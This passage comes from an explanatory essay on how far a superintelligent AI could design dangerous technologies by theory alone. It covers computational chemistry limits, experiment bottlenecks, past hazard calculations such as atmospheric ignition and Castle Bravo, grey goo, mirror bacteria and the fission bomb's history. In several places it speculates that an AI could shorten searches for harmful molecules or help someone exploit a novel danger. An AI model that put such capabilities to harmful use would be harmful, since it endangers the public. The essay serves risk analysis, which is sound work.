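Chemists usually avoid this with density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the list of combinations with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid, however many electrons there are. DFT would be exact if anyone knew one of its terms, the exchange–correlation functional, which covers the subtler quantum effects that electrons have on one another. Chemists use approximations for this term, and the more accurate ones generally take more computation.

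Later in 2023, the physicist who had criticized Yudkowsky's claim argued that these methods are too inaccurate or too slow to replace the laboratory. The main example was the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED and whether a material is useful in a computer chip. A cheap approximation often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. A better method, GW, was still wrong by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide in calculations from 2006. If the cheap method takes a minute for 100 electrons, and we ignore everything except how the costs grow, the times compare like this:

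| Electrons | Cheap method (cost grows as N³) | GW (cost grows as N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The essay concluded that no existing method could calculate the band gap of an arbitrary material to within 1 per cent. A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but nobody knows how much better the best possible one would be. The essay did not settle whether machine learning could better approximate the unknown term in density functional theory (DFT).

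Since then, machine learning has improved it. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network that calculates the exchange–correlation term. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences that they had calculated with slower and more accurate methods, along with some public data. On a standard set of chemical problems, its average error, weighted across the different kinds of problem, is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. That is lower than the error of the leading approximations in a class that needs more computation, even though Skala's computing time still grows only as N³. Adding training data made Skala more accurate without making it slower to use.

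It has not reached chemical accuracy, which is an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Small errors matter because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in that energy changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 2.8 changes it by a factor of more than 100.

An approximation learned from examples may also fail on cases unlike them. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) tested Skala on solids, although it had learned only from atoms and molecules. For 13 crystalline forms of ice, its predictions of the energy holding the crystal together differed from a high-quality reference calculation by only 0.3 kilocalories per mole on average. Skala was less accurate on band gaps, with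 an average error of 0.43 electronvolts across 15 materials. An error of that size would be nearly 40 per cent of silicon's band gap, which is about 1.1 electronvolts. That average error is about as good as that of widely used methods that need more computation, but nowhere near the 1 per cent standard. Skala also consistently placed atoms in crystals too close together.

By 2026 machine learning had weakened the trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation required, but experiments were still necessary. Even a perfect calculation would describe an ideal material, but the properties of a real block of silicon depend on its impurities, temperature and history, which somebody has to measure.

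But people looking for a new material or molecule may not need such precise predictions. If ten of 10,000 candidates work, and a calculation keeps nine of those ten while wrongly keeping 1 per cent of the rest, the laboratory would have to test 109 candidates instead of 10,000. More than nine in ten of those would still fail, a disappointment that Luise and colleagues say chemists often have with computer screening, but the calculation would have removed almost 99 per cent of the tests. The same applies to a search for something dangerous. The limits of computational chemistry are therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could design a novel molecule that works first time, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could shorten the search.

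### Hard, chaotic and irreducible problems

Some sceptics make a more general argument from the mathematics of computing. Many useful problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route through a list of cities, are NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most experts believe that none exists. If adding a few cities can make such a problem many times harder, even an enormously more powerful AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can.

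Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers this argument. The mathematical results concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst. People rarely need such a guarantee. They have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. They can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on the floor to help a warehouse robot that navigates poorly. Two thinkers who face the same mathematical limits can also differ greatly in speed.

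This is convincing when a nearly right answer is nearly as good as the right one. A travelling salesman can use a route that is 0.05 per cent too long, but a device with 39 of its 40 choices correct may be useless. Approximation helps least with isolated designs that gradual search can't reach, so the sceptics' argument is stronger for those. In codebreaking, too, a nearly correct key normally reveals nothing, but attackers often avoid the mathematics by stealing keys or exploiting software faults, as Gwern notes. It is unknown whether physical design problems can usually be bypassed in a similar way.

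Chaos is a different obstacle. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until they spoil the forecast. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. Greater intelligence can't do much about this, because the missing information is in details too small for anyone to measure.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a related claim about systems that are not necessarily chaotic. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to perform about as many steps as the process itself takes. *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that an AI cannot skip these steps any more than a person can. *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* adds that such systems also contain unlimited "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple regularities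 make shortcuts possible. On his account, science consists of finding and using these pockets.

Chaos and irreducibility restrict forecasters more than designers. A weather forecaster has to predict whatever the atmosphere does, but an engineer can choose a machine whose behaviour is easy to calculate, and can add controls to keep it stable. An AI searching for new technologies could likewise consider only designs whose behaviour it could predict. It would miss some dangers, including ones that people might discover by accident, but many could still remain among the predictable designs.

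### How fast experiments can go

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tries to bring these limits together. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and lists five things that can hold it back:

1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
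2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
4. Laws, habits and ethical limits constrain what people can do.
5. Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects data and social constraints to limit progress severely at first and then to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that these constraints are so tight that greater intelligence would add very little.

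Amodei's best evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If they were held up by the lack of an idea, greater intelligence could have saved much of that time. The example is suggestive, but it is easier to see in hindsight which old observation was worth pursuing. The tenfold figure is a guess, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

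A hypothetical project shows how the bottleneck might shrink. The project takes ten years, with five years of thinking and 20 rounds of experiments that last three months each, every round depending on the one before. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the total to just over five years, which is less than a twofold improvement. Even faster thinking would save almost nothing more, because the experiments alone take five years. But if the AI also chooses its experiments well enough to need only eight rounds, the project takes about two years. If an automated laboratory then cuts each round to a month, the project takes less than nine months. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for experiments, and better analysis can't shorten the wait if the cells need a month to grow.

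In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that robots could gather data faster and on a much larger scale than people do, but that nobody can remove every bottleneck, and new ones will appear as the old ones go. He still expects a superintelligence to speed up science greatly. Neither he nor Amodei measures how much of the waiting time an AI could save.

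Most of these examples come from medicine, so they may also overstate the delay for harmful technologies. A new drug has to be safe and effective in a wide range of patients, and regulators require years of trials to establish that. Somebody who wanted to cause harm would not need to meet this standard or ask permission, though they would have to test in secret and with fewer resources. Developers of a medical defence would usually still have to run the trials, so the need for testing could slow the defence more than the attack.

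### From mathematics to societies

The table ranks six fields by how much people or machines could achieve in them by thought and computation alone. The ranking is a judgement based on the arguments above, and individual inventions can be exceptions. Fields can move up as researchers record more facts. For example, predicting a protein's shape depended heavily on laboratory work until decades of published measurements gave AI systems enough examples to learn from.

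| Field | What thought and computation can settle | What still needs observation or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and cryptography | Almost everything, including new kinds of code and ways to break them | Whether a real device behaves like the mathematical model |
| Software | Most flaws in code that the searcher can read and run | How a particular network is set up, and how people use it |
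| Well-modelled engineering | Designs that use familiar materials under familiar conditions | Manufacturing faults, wear and untested conditions |
| Chemistry | Approximate energies, and short lists of promising molecules | Whether a synthesis works, the effects of impurities, and properties that need greater accuracy |
| Biology | Some structures and effects that resemble recorded ones | Unknown mechanisms, whole organisms and differences between individuals |
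| Societies | General incentives and rough scenarios | How particular people and institutions respond, which may change once they hear the prediction |

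## Hazard calculations made before a technology exists

People have several times used theory to judge how dangerous a technology would be before anyone could build it. A superintelligence looking for new technologies would do the same kind of work, and so would anyone trying to anticipate what it might find. We can now compare some of the past judgements with what happened.

### Exploratory engineering

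K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, calls one method of this kind exploratory engineering. The engineer relies on physics that experiments have already confirmed, sketches a machine nobody can make yet, and checks that it would still work if the uncertain quantities turned out much worse than expected. The goal is to show that at least one design of a certain class would work, which sets a lower bound on what later engineers could do. The method doesn't predict what people will build or find the best design.

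The early theory of spaceflight is a good example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the change in speed, Δv, that a rocket can achieve:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and m₁ is the mass without it. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must be about 88 per cent fuel at launch, or 93 per cent if the exhaust is a fifth slower than expected. Either fraction is difficult but possible to achieve, especially for a rocket that drops its empty tanks. Half a century before the first satellite, somebody who understood the equation could have known that spaceflight was possible, though not when it would happen or what it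 would cost.

Exploratory engineers can choose slow, heavy or wasteful designs whose behaviour is simple to calculate, since one working design is enough to prove that a machine is possible. People who want to show that something is safe can't limit themselves to easy cases, because their proof has to cover everything that could physically happen. An advance calculation is therefore better suited to revealing a danger than to ruling one out.

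### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The best-known attempt to rule out a hazard before the technology existed began in 1942. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces it to a meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the energy from that fusion heated the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by July 1945, when the laboratory tested the first bomb. That October, Teller wrote to a colleague that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

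In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. The team calculated the two rates separately:

1. For the energy produced, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei were about as likely to react as their physical size allows, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that they thought possible.
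2. For the energy lost, they calculated how fast the hot electrons would radiate X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so the energy would escape.

The "safety factor" was the energy lost divided by the energy produced. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, so the reaction would die out, but it shrank as the air got hotter and fell below 3 at around 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first bomb had fissioned about one kilogram.

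The abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, rules out such temperatures only for bombs that do not "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", and Teller was already hoping to build much larger ones. The report ends by saying that the air might burn in some more complicated way that the team had not considered, and it calls for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, made a similar objection that year before an underwater test. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

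In the early 1950s, Alex Zucker and Harry Reynolds made the missing measurement at Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. According to Y-12, they built a machine to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another and found that the nuclei reacted too rarely for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke explain that the true rate was lower than Teller's team had assumed, and that a bomb heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at another American weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. Even then, the trigger would have to be a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

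The calculation's conclusion was right, and its errors overstated the danger. As with the colliders, our survival is weak evidence of this. The Oak Ridge measurement is better evidence, because Zucker and Reynolds would have lived to report a result showing that the calculation had understated the danger.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the ignition report, Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Planners expected about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Other accounts give a range, such as 6 to 7 megatons in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen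 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The public anger that followed contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter one, lithium-6, to add to the explosion and treated the other, lithium-7, as inert. But lithium-7 also produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and this more than doubled the yield.

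Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show how little physicists knew about the reaction. Physicists had not taken significant interest in its details at the relevant energy until 1953, probably because few laboratories could produce neutrons that fast. One of the first papers on the subject came out on the day of the test, and its estimate for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had a new estimate based mostly on existing measurements. Much of the evidence was therefore available soon after people had a reason to look for it.

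Nielsen tells the two stories together and is glad that the physicists' mistake was about the lithium reaction rather than the nitrogen one. That was partly luck, but the two groups also handled uncertainty differently. Both had poor data on a crucial reaction. Teller's team assumed that the nitrogen reaction was about as strong as it could be, while the Bravo designers assumed that the lithium-7 reaction didn't matter. Underestimating the nitrogen reaction by a factor of seven would have eliminated Teller's team's whole safety margin at the highest temperatures, but their pessimistic assumption left almost no room for such an underestimate. The Bravo planners had a forecast of the likely yield and no comparable upper limit.

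This difference also makes it hard to estimate an error rate from the two cases. Only the ignition study was meant to set a limit, so one success and one failure do not mean that half of all safety calculations are wrong.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give a way to allow for errors of this kind. A calculated probability of disaster applies only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the real probability, we have to add the cases where it is flawed:

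P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent risk of disaster if it does, the sum is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the calculated risk even smaller would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. If we put that number into the formula in place of one in a billion, the answer is still one in 100,000.

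A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient. Physicists writing a safety report are probably more careful with arithmetic, but their calculations are much longer. An argument with 30 steps, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of error, has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

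A calculation can also be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. Ord and colleagues distinguish the calculation from the model, which is the simplified picture of the particular case, and from the underlying theory. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, since the designers understood nuclear physics but left out a reaction that mattered. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He worked from the planet's heat, and nobody yet knew that radioactive elements produce more of it. His estimate was 20 to 40 million years, and the true age is more than a hundred times greater. An independent check of the arithmetic would not have caught either mistake.

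The formula's weakness is that its result depends almost entirely on the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which can rarely be estimated well. The table shows how the result changes with this risk when the report and the chance of a flaw stay the same.

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in a million |
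| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A bad argument for safety doesn't make a thing dangerous, so the right row depends on the other reasons to expect safety. There were other reasons to expect that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. One is that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released roughly a hundred million megatons without setting off a nuclear reaction in the air, although the air did not get nearly as hot as it does in a nuclear explosion.

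A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the extra risk in the worked example falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, for example because they rely on the same measurement, the extra risk is about one in a million.

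Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters only where someone has proposed a plausible mechanism for disaster and the stakes are very high. Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows how a dropped pencil could do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. The chance of a flaw should also make us less sure of arguments that something is almost certainly possible or dangerous.

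### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler applied exploratory engineering mainly to machines the size of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued that such machines could build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely, so that chemical bonds formed only where the designer wanted them. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar in principle when they build proteins. Drexler favoured stiff, diamond-like parts because their motion is easier to predict.

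A machine that can build almost anything might also build copies of itself. Drexler imagined one that could do so in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion machines. If the machines could live on plants and animals, they might consume the biosphere, a possibility he called grey goo. He also pointed out that this growth stops when the machines run out of suitable materials.

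Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, published the first detailed calculation of this danger in 2000. Replicators would need energy to take living matter apart and rebuild it, and that energy would end up as heat. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat and so be easier to detect. Like the ignition study, his argument is about how energy is produced and lost, but it shows only that people would have some warning, whereas the ignition study showed that the process would stop.

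Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the machines could not work, for two reasons. A machine would need to control all of the many atoms involved in a chemical reaction at once, but its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atoms they held would often bond to them and stay attached. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes already do without such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that nobody had shown how to get the same control without enzymes.

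Smalley gave good reasons to expect difficulty, but he did not prove that no design could work, as he needed to do to refute the claim that some design would. Drexler's case was much less secure than Tsiolkovsky's. The rocket equation involves a few quantities that people had measured, while a molecular factory depends on a great many reactions, each of which has to succeed almost every time. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that people could do theoretical calculations but could not reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended experiments.

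In 2023 the computational physicist titotal reviewed laboratory attempts to build diamond-like structures by mechanical positioning. There were many simulations, but no laboratory had used the method to build even a small piece of diamond. A British project to test some of the proposals had struggled with the basic task of preparing a suitable microscope tip. titotal therefore considered the technology very distant and an unlikely way for an AI to cause harm quickly.

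The field has advanced a little since then. In 2025, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported a technique in which designed molecules repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms off a silicon tip. The technique controls individual chemical bonds, but it is still a very long way from a factory. Chemists and biologists have made much more progress with machines built from DNA and protein, which is closer to a route Drexler suggested in 1981.

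Drexler's lower bound had no date attached, so slow progress does not refute it. Few people have worked on the problem, and they have had little money. In the terms used earlier, he described a peak but no path to it, and the best tools for building his machines would be the machines themselves. A superintelligence might find a path, but most of the information it lacked would be experimental results.

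The fear of grey goo has weakened for a different reason. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-living replicators, which would be complicated and inefficient, so nobody was likely to make one by accident. Somebody could still try to make one on purpose.

### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case is the mirror bacterium, an organism that nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms. Life on Earth almost always builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that such an organism could be exceptionally dangerous, and published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the claim.

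The argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous starts with how living things recognize one another, which is largely by shape. Immune systems detect many bacteria by molecules that fit particular receptors, and a mirror bacterium's molecules, being mirror images of the usual ones, often would not fit. Viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. If it could find enough food, it might therefore spread through soil and water with few natural enemies and cause lethal infections in many kinds of animals and plants. Medicines might protect some people, but not whole ecosystems.

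Evolution is not expected to produce mirror bacteria from existing life. Mutations change a gene's sequence, but the cell's machinery determines the handedness of the resulting protein, so no mutation can turn a protein into its mirror image. The machinery and the molecules it works on would also have to be reversed, and a partly reversed cell would not survive. Mirror bacteria are therefore about as clear an example as biology offers of one of Maynard Smith's islands. Deliberate designers might be able to cross the gap because they don't need every intermediate stage to be alive, so the argument from nature offers little reassurance here.

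Critics have questioned several steps. A mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues had considered this and noted that some nutrients have no handedness, and that some ordinary bacteria can live on those alone. Parts of the immune system might also respond to damage or to general chemical properties instead of precise shapes. Other critics accept that the organism could be dangerous but think it too remote to justify limits on present research. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory works with mirror-image molecules, has defended continuing to study them. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues also wanted to allow work on such drugs, and thought that a complete mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

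Nobody can settle the main question by experiment without making the organism. But a warning requires less certainty than a reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that disaster requires the bacterium to find food, escape its natural enemies, evade immune systems, and spread faster than people can contain it. If each of these four conditions independently has a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all four is 24 per cent. At 30 per cent each, it is still about 0.8 per cent, far too high for an experiment that could kill a large share of life on Earth. By contrast, a calculated risk of one in a billion offers almost no reassurance if there is even a small chance that the calculation is flawed.

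The case is also evidence that a novel threat can lie in published knowledge for a long time. Biologists had discussed mirror life for decades, and had known since at least the 1990s that mirror-image proteins provoke weak immune responses in animals. But few people had connected these facts and asked what mirror life would do outside the laboratory. An AI that made such a connection sooner could warn people or help someone exploit the danger.

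Nielsen notes that many of the scientists who had been pursuing elements of mirror life out of curiosity signed the paper warning of its dangers and publicly gave up the work. During 2025, researchers discussed the problem at a biotechnology meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering 50 years earlier, and at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its recommendation does not bind governments. The scientists involved broadly agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they still disagree about how early in the research to stop.

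## Case histories of dangerous and harmless inventions

A warning about something nobody has made can't show how people reach a new technology in practice. Finished inventions can, and they are easier to compare if we put the same five questions to each:

1. What did the inventors get from theory?
2. What did they need from an accident or an observation?
3. Was there a path of small improvements from something people already had?
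4. How long did it take to get from the idea to a working device?
5. Did experts of the time see it coming?

The fission bomb deserves the longest discussion because it is the best-documented case of a destructive technology that people reached through theory, and because several countries attempted it at once.

### A generation of speculation

Scientists suspected that atoms held enormous energy long before anyone could release it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator, and in 1914 H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces this speculation over four decades. Many eminent scientists took part, yet the discovery of fission, which made a bomb possible, still came as a shock.

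Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, was the best-known doubter of atomic energy. In 1932 two of his colleagues at Cambridge split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a good deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the splits released. The next year Rutherford said that talk of using atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "moonshine", and he was right about the reactions he knew of.

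He had also made a weaker argument, once telling a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration because, if it were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". This is the argument from nature, and in this case we can check it. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a fission chain reaction about two billion years earlier, releasing energy slowly and without an explosion. The process had happened naturally in a harmless form, so the planet's survival was poor evidence about what a designer could do with it.

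### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about Rutherford's remark in London in September 1933 and was annoyed by it. He later said that the answer came to him as he crossed a street. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the number would double at every step. Getting useful energy from a lump of material takes more than 10^20 reactions, and doubling from a single reaction reaches that number in 67 steps.

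When Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, he knew of no element that could sustain one. He wanted to test elements one by one, beginning with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. He asked the British authorities to keep the patent secret, but it mostly described reactions that would not have worked, and some of them needed clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. According to Physics Today (1976), Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction entirely unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian, argues that these physicists weren't unimaginative, because the patent assumed a phenomenon that no experiment had shown to exist.

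Katja Grace conducted that interview for a study of whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foresight. She did the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions, with a warning that nobody had vetted them separately. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make bombs thousands of times as powerful as existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. But his patent didn't keep the idea secret or interest the military.

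Szilard foresaw the danger but was wrong about the mechanism. For five years he could do very little with his idea, because it depended on fission, which nobody had noticed yet. His early start helped him see the importance of fission as soon as he heard of it.

### Four years of unrecognized fission

The evidence existed for most of that time. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei without realizing it. They thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize in 1938 partly for that work. Physicists expected a neutron to stick to a nucleus or chip a small piece off it, so they weren't looking for a complete split. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

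In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found a much lighter element among the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) remarks that the idea of fission looks simple in retrospect, although it had eluded the world's physicists and chemists for four years.

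The next step was easy by comparison. Before the discovery, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news broke in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Once people had the observation, any good nuclear physicist could work out the theory that had made Szilard look like a crank.

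A better reasoner who had seen Fermi's results might have recognized fission in 1934, or at least asked for the chemical test that would confirm it. Without those results, it could have inferred from published atomic masses that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. But it would have needed experiments to learn whether a neutron could cause the split, and whether the split would free enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

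### From a calculation to an industry

Szilard tried to stop the neutron measurements from being published. He persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but in the spring of 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. MIRI says the publication prompted several powers to start weapons programmes.

Most physicists still didn't expect a bomb soon. Fermi thought the danger too speculative to worry about much. Niels Bohr said that building a bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory. An early published estimate put the uranium needed at many tonnes, more than any aircraft of the time could carry. Early in 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, considered the rarer form of uranium by itself. They concluded that a bomb could be small enough to carry, and described it in a secret memorandum for the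 British government.

The memorandum is the closest example in this story to design purely from theory, because two people identified a workable weapon on paper years before anyone could build it. Their rough figures changed what officials thought possible. A British committee followed up on the work and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American programme filed away his copy of the report without showing it to the scientists. The United States committed itself only after an emissary from Britain crossed the Atlantic to find out why nobody had replied. Wellerstein told Grace that this visit mattered far more than the letter Einstein and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939.

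The first working bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Ord divides this period into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The whole American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand of the American population. The British committee had estimated the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times that.

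Ord separates "insight", the sudden progress that talented individuals can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and labour can buy. The atomic bomb was nearly all grind when measured by cost. Research took only about 8 per cent of the budget, while building the plants took about two thirds. Ord warns that such figures understate the difficulty of the insight, because capable scientists were scarce and no government could have hired many more of them during the war. An AI with expert skills would remove that scarcity, but on these figures it would still have needed the factories.

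The Manhattan Project might have needed less labour. Producing the uranium for a bomb was the most expensive part of the programme, and wartime engineers gave up on a promising method that small teams made work after the war. It turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as its rivals. Ord judges that the missing innovations were fairly minor and used existing engineering. Better thinking would have replaced a great deal of labour in this case, so the project's size is not a reliable measure of how much industry a bomb requires.

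Scientists also made serious mistakes that only experiment could reveal. The British and Germans both mismeasured how well one common material would work in a reactor and abandoned it. The Americans eventually told the British about their error, but the Germans never discovered theirs. A superintelligence that relied on the same published measurement would have started with the same wrong number, although it might have noticed that the number looked odd.

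Knowing that a bomb could work was valuable too. Governments had hesitated partly because they might spend enormous sums and get nothing. Ord points out that the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima removed that doubt. More generally, announcing that a new kind of weapon is possible may help others to build it, even if the announcement doesn't reveal how.

### Which sense the bomb fits

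Improving chemical explosives could not have led to the fission bomb. Chemical explosives work by rearranging the bonds between atoms, and centuries of improvement since gunpowder have raised their energy per kilogram by only a small factor. Fission releases millions of times as much. A tinkerer also couldn't have started with a weak nuclear bomb and improved it, because below a certain threshold there is no explosion, and no sign that a larger one is possible.

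Reactors may have offered another path to the bomb. All five great powers that worked on fission during the war began studying reactors, for research and power, before they knew that a reactor could also produce material for a bomb. In a peaceful world, engineers might have developed reactors step by step for electricity and found themselves close to a weapon. But even then, they would have needed nuclear theory before the first step made sense.

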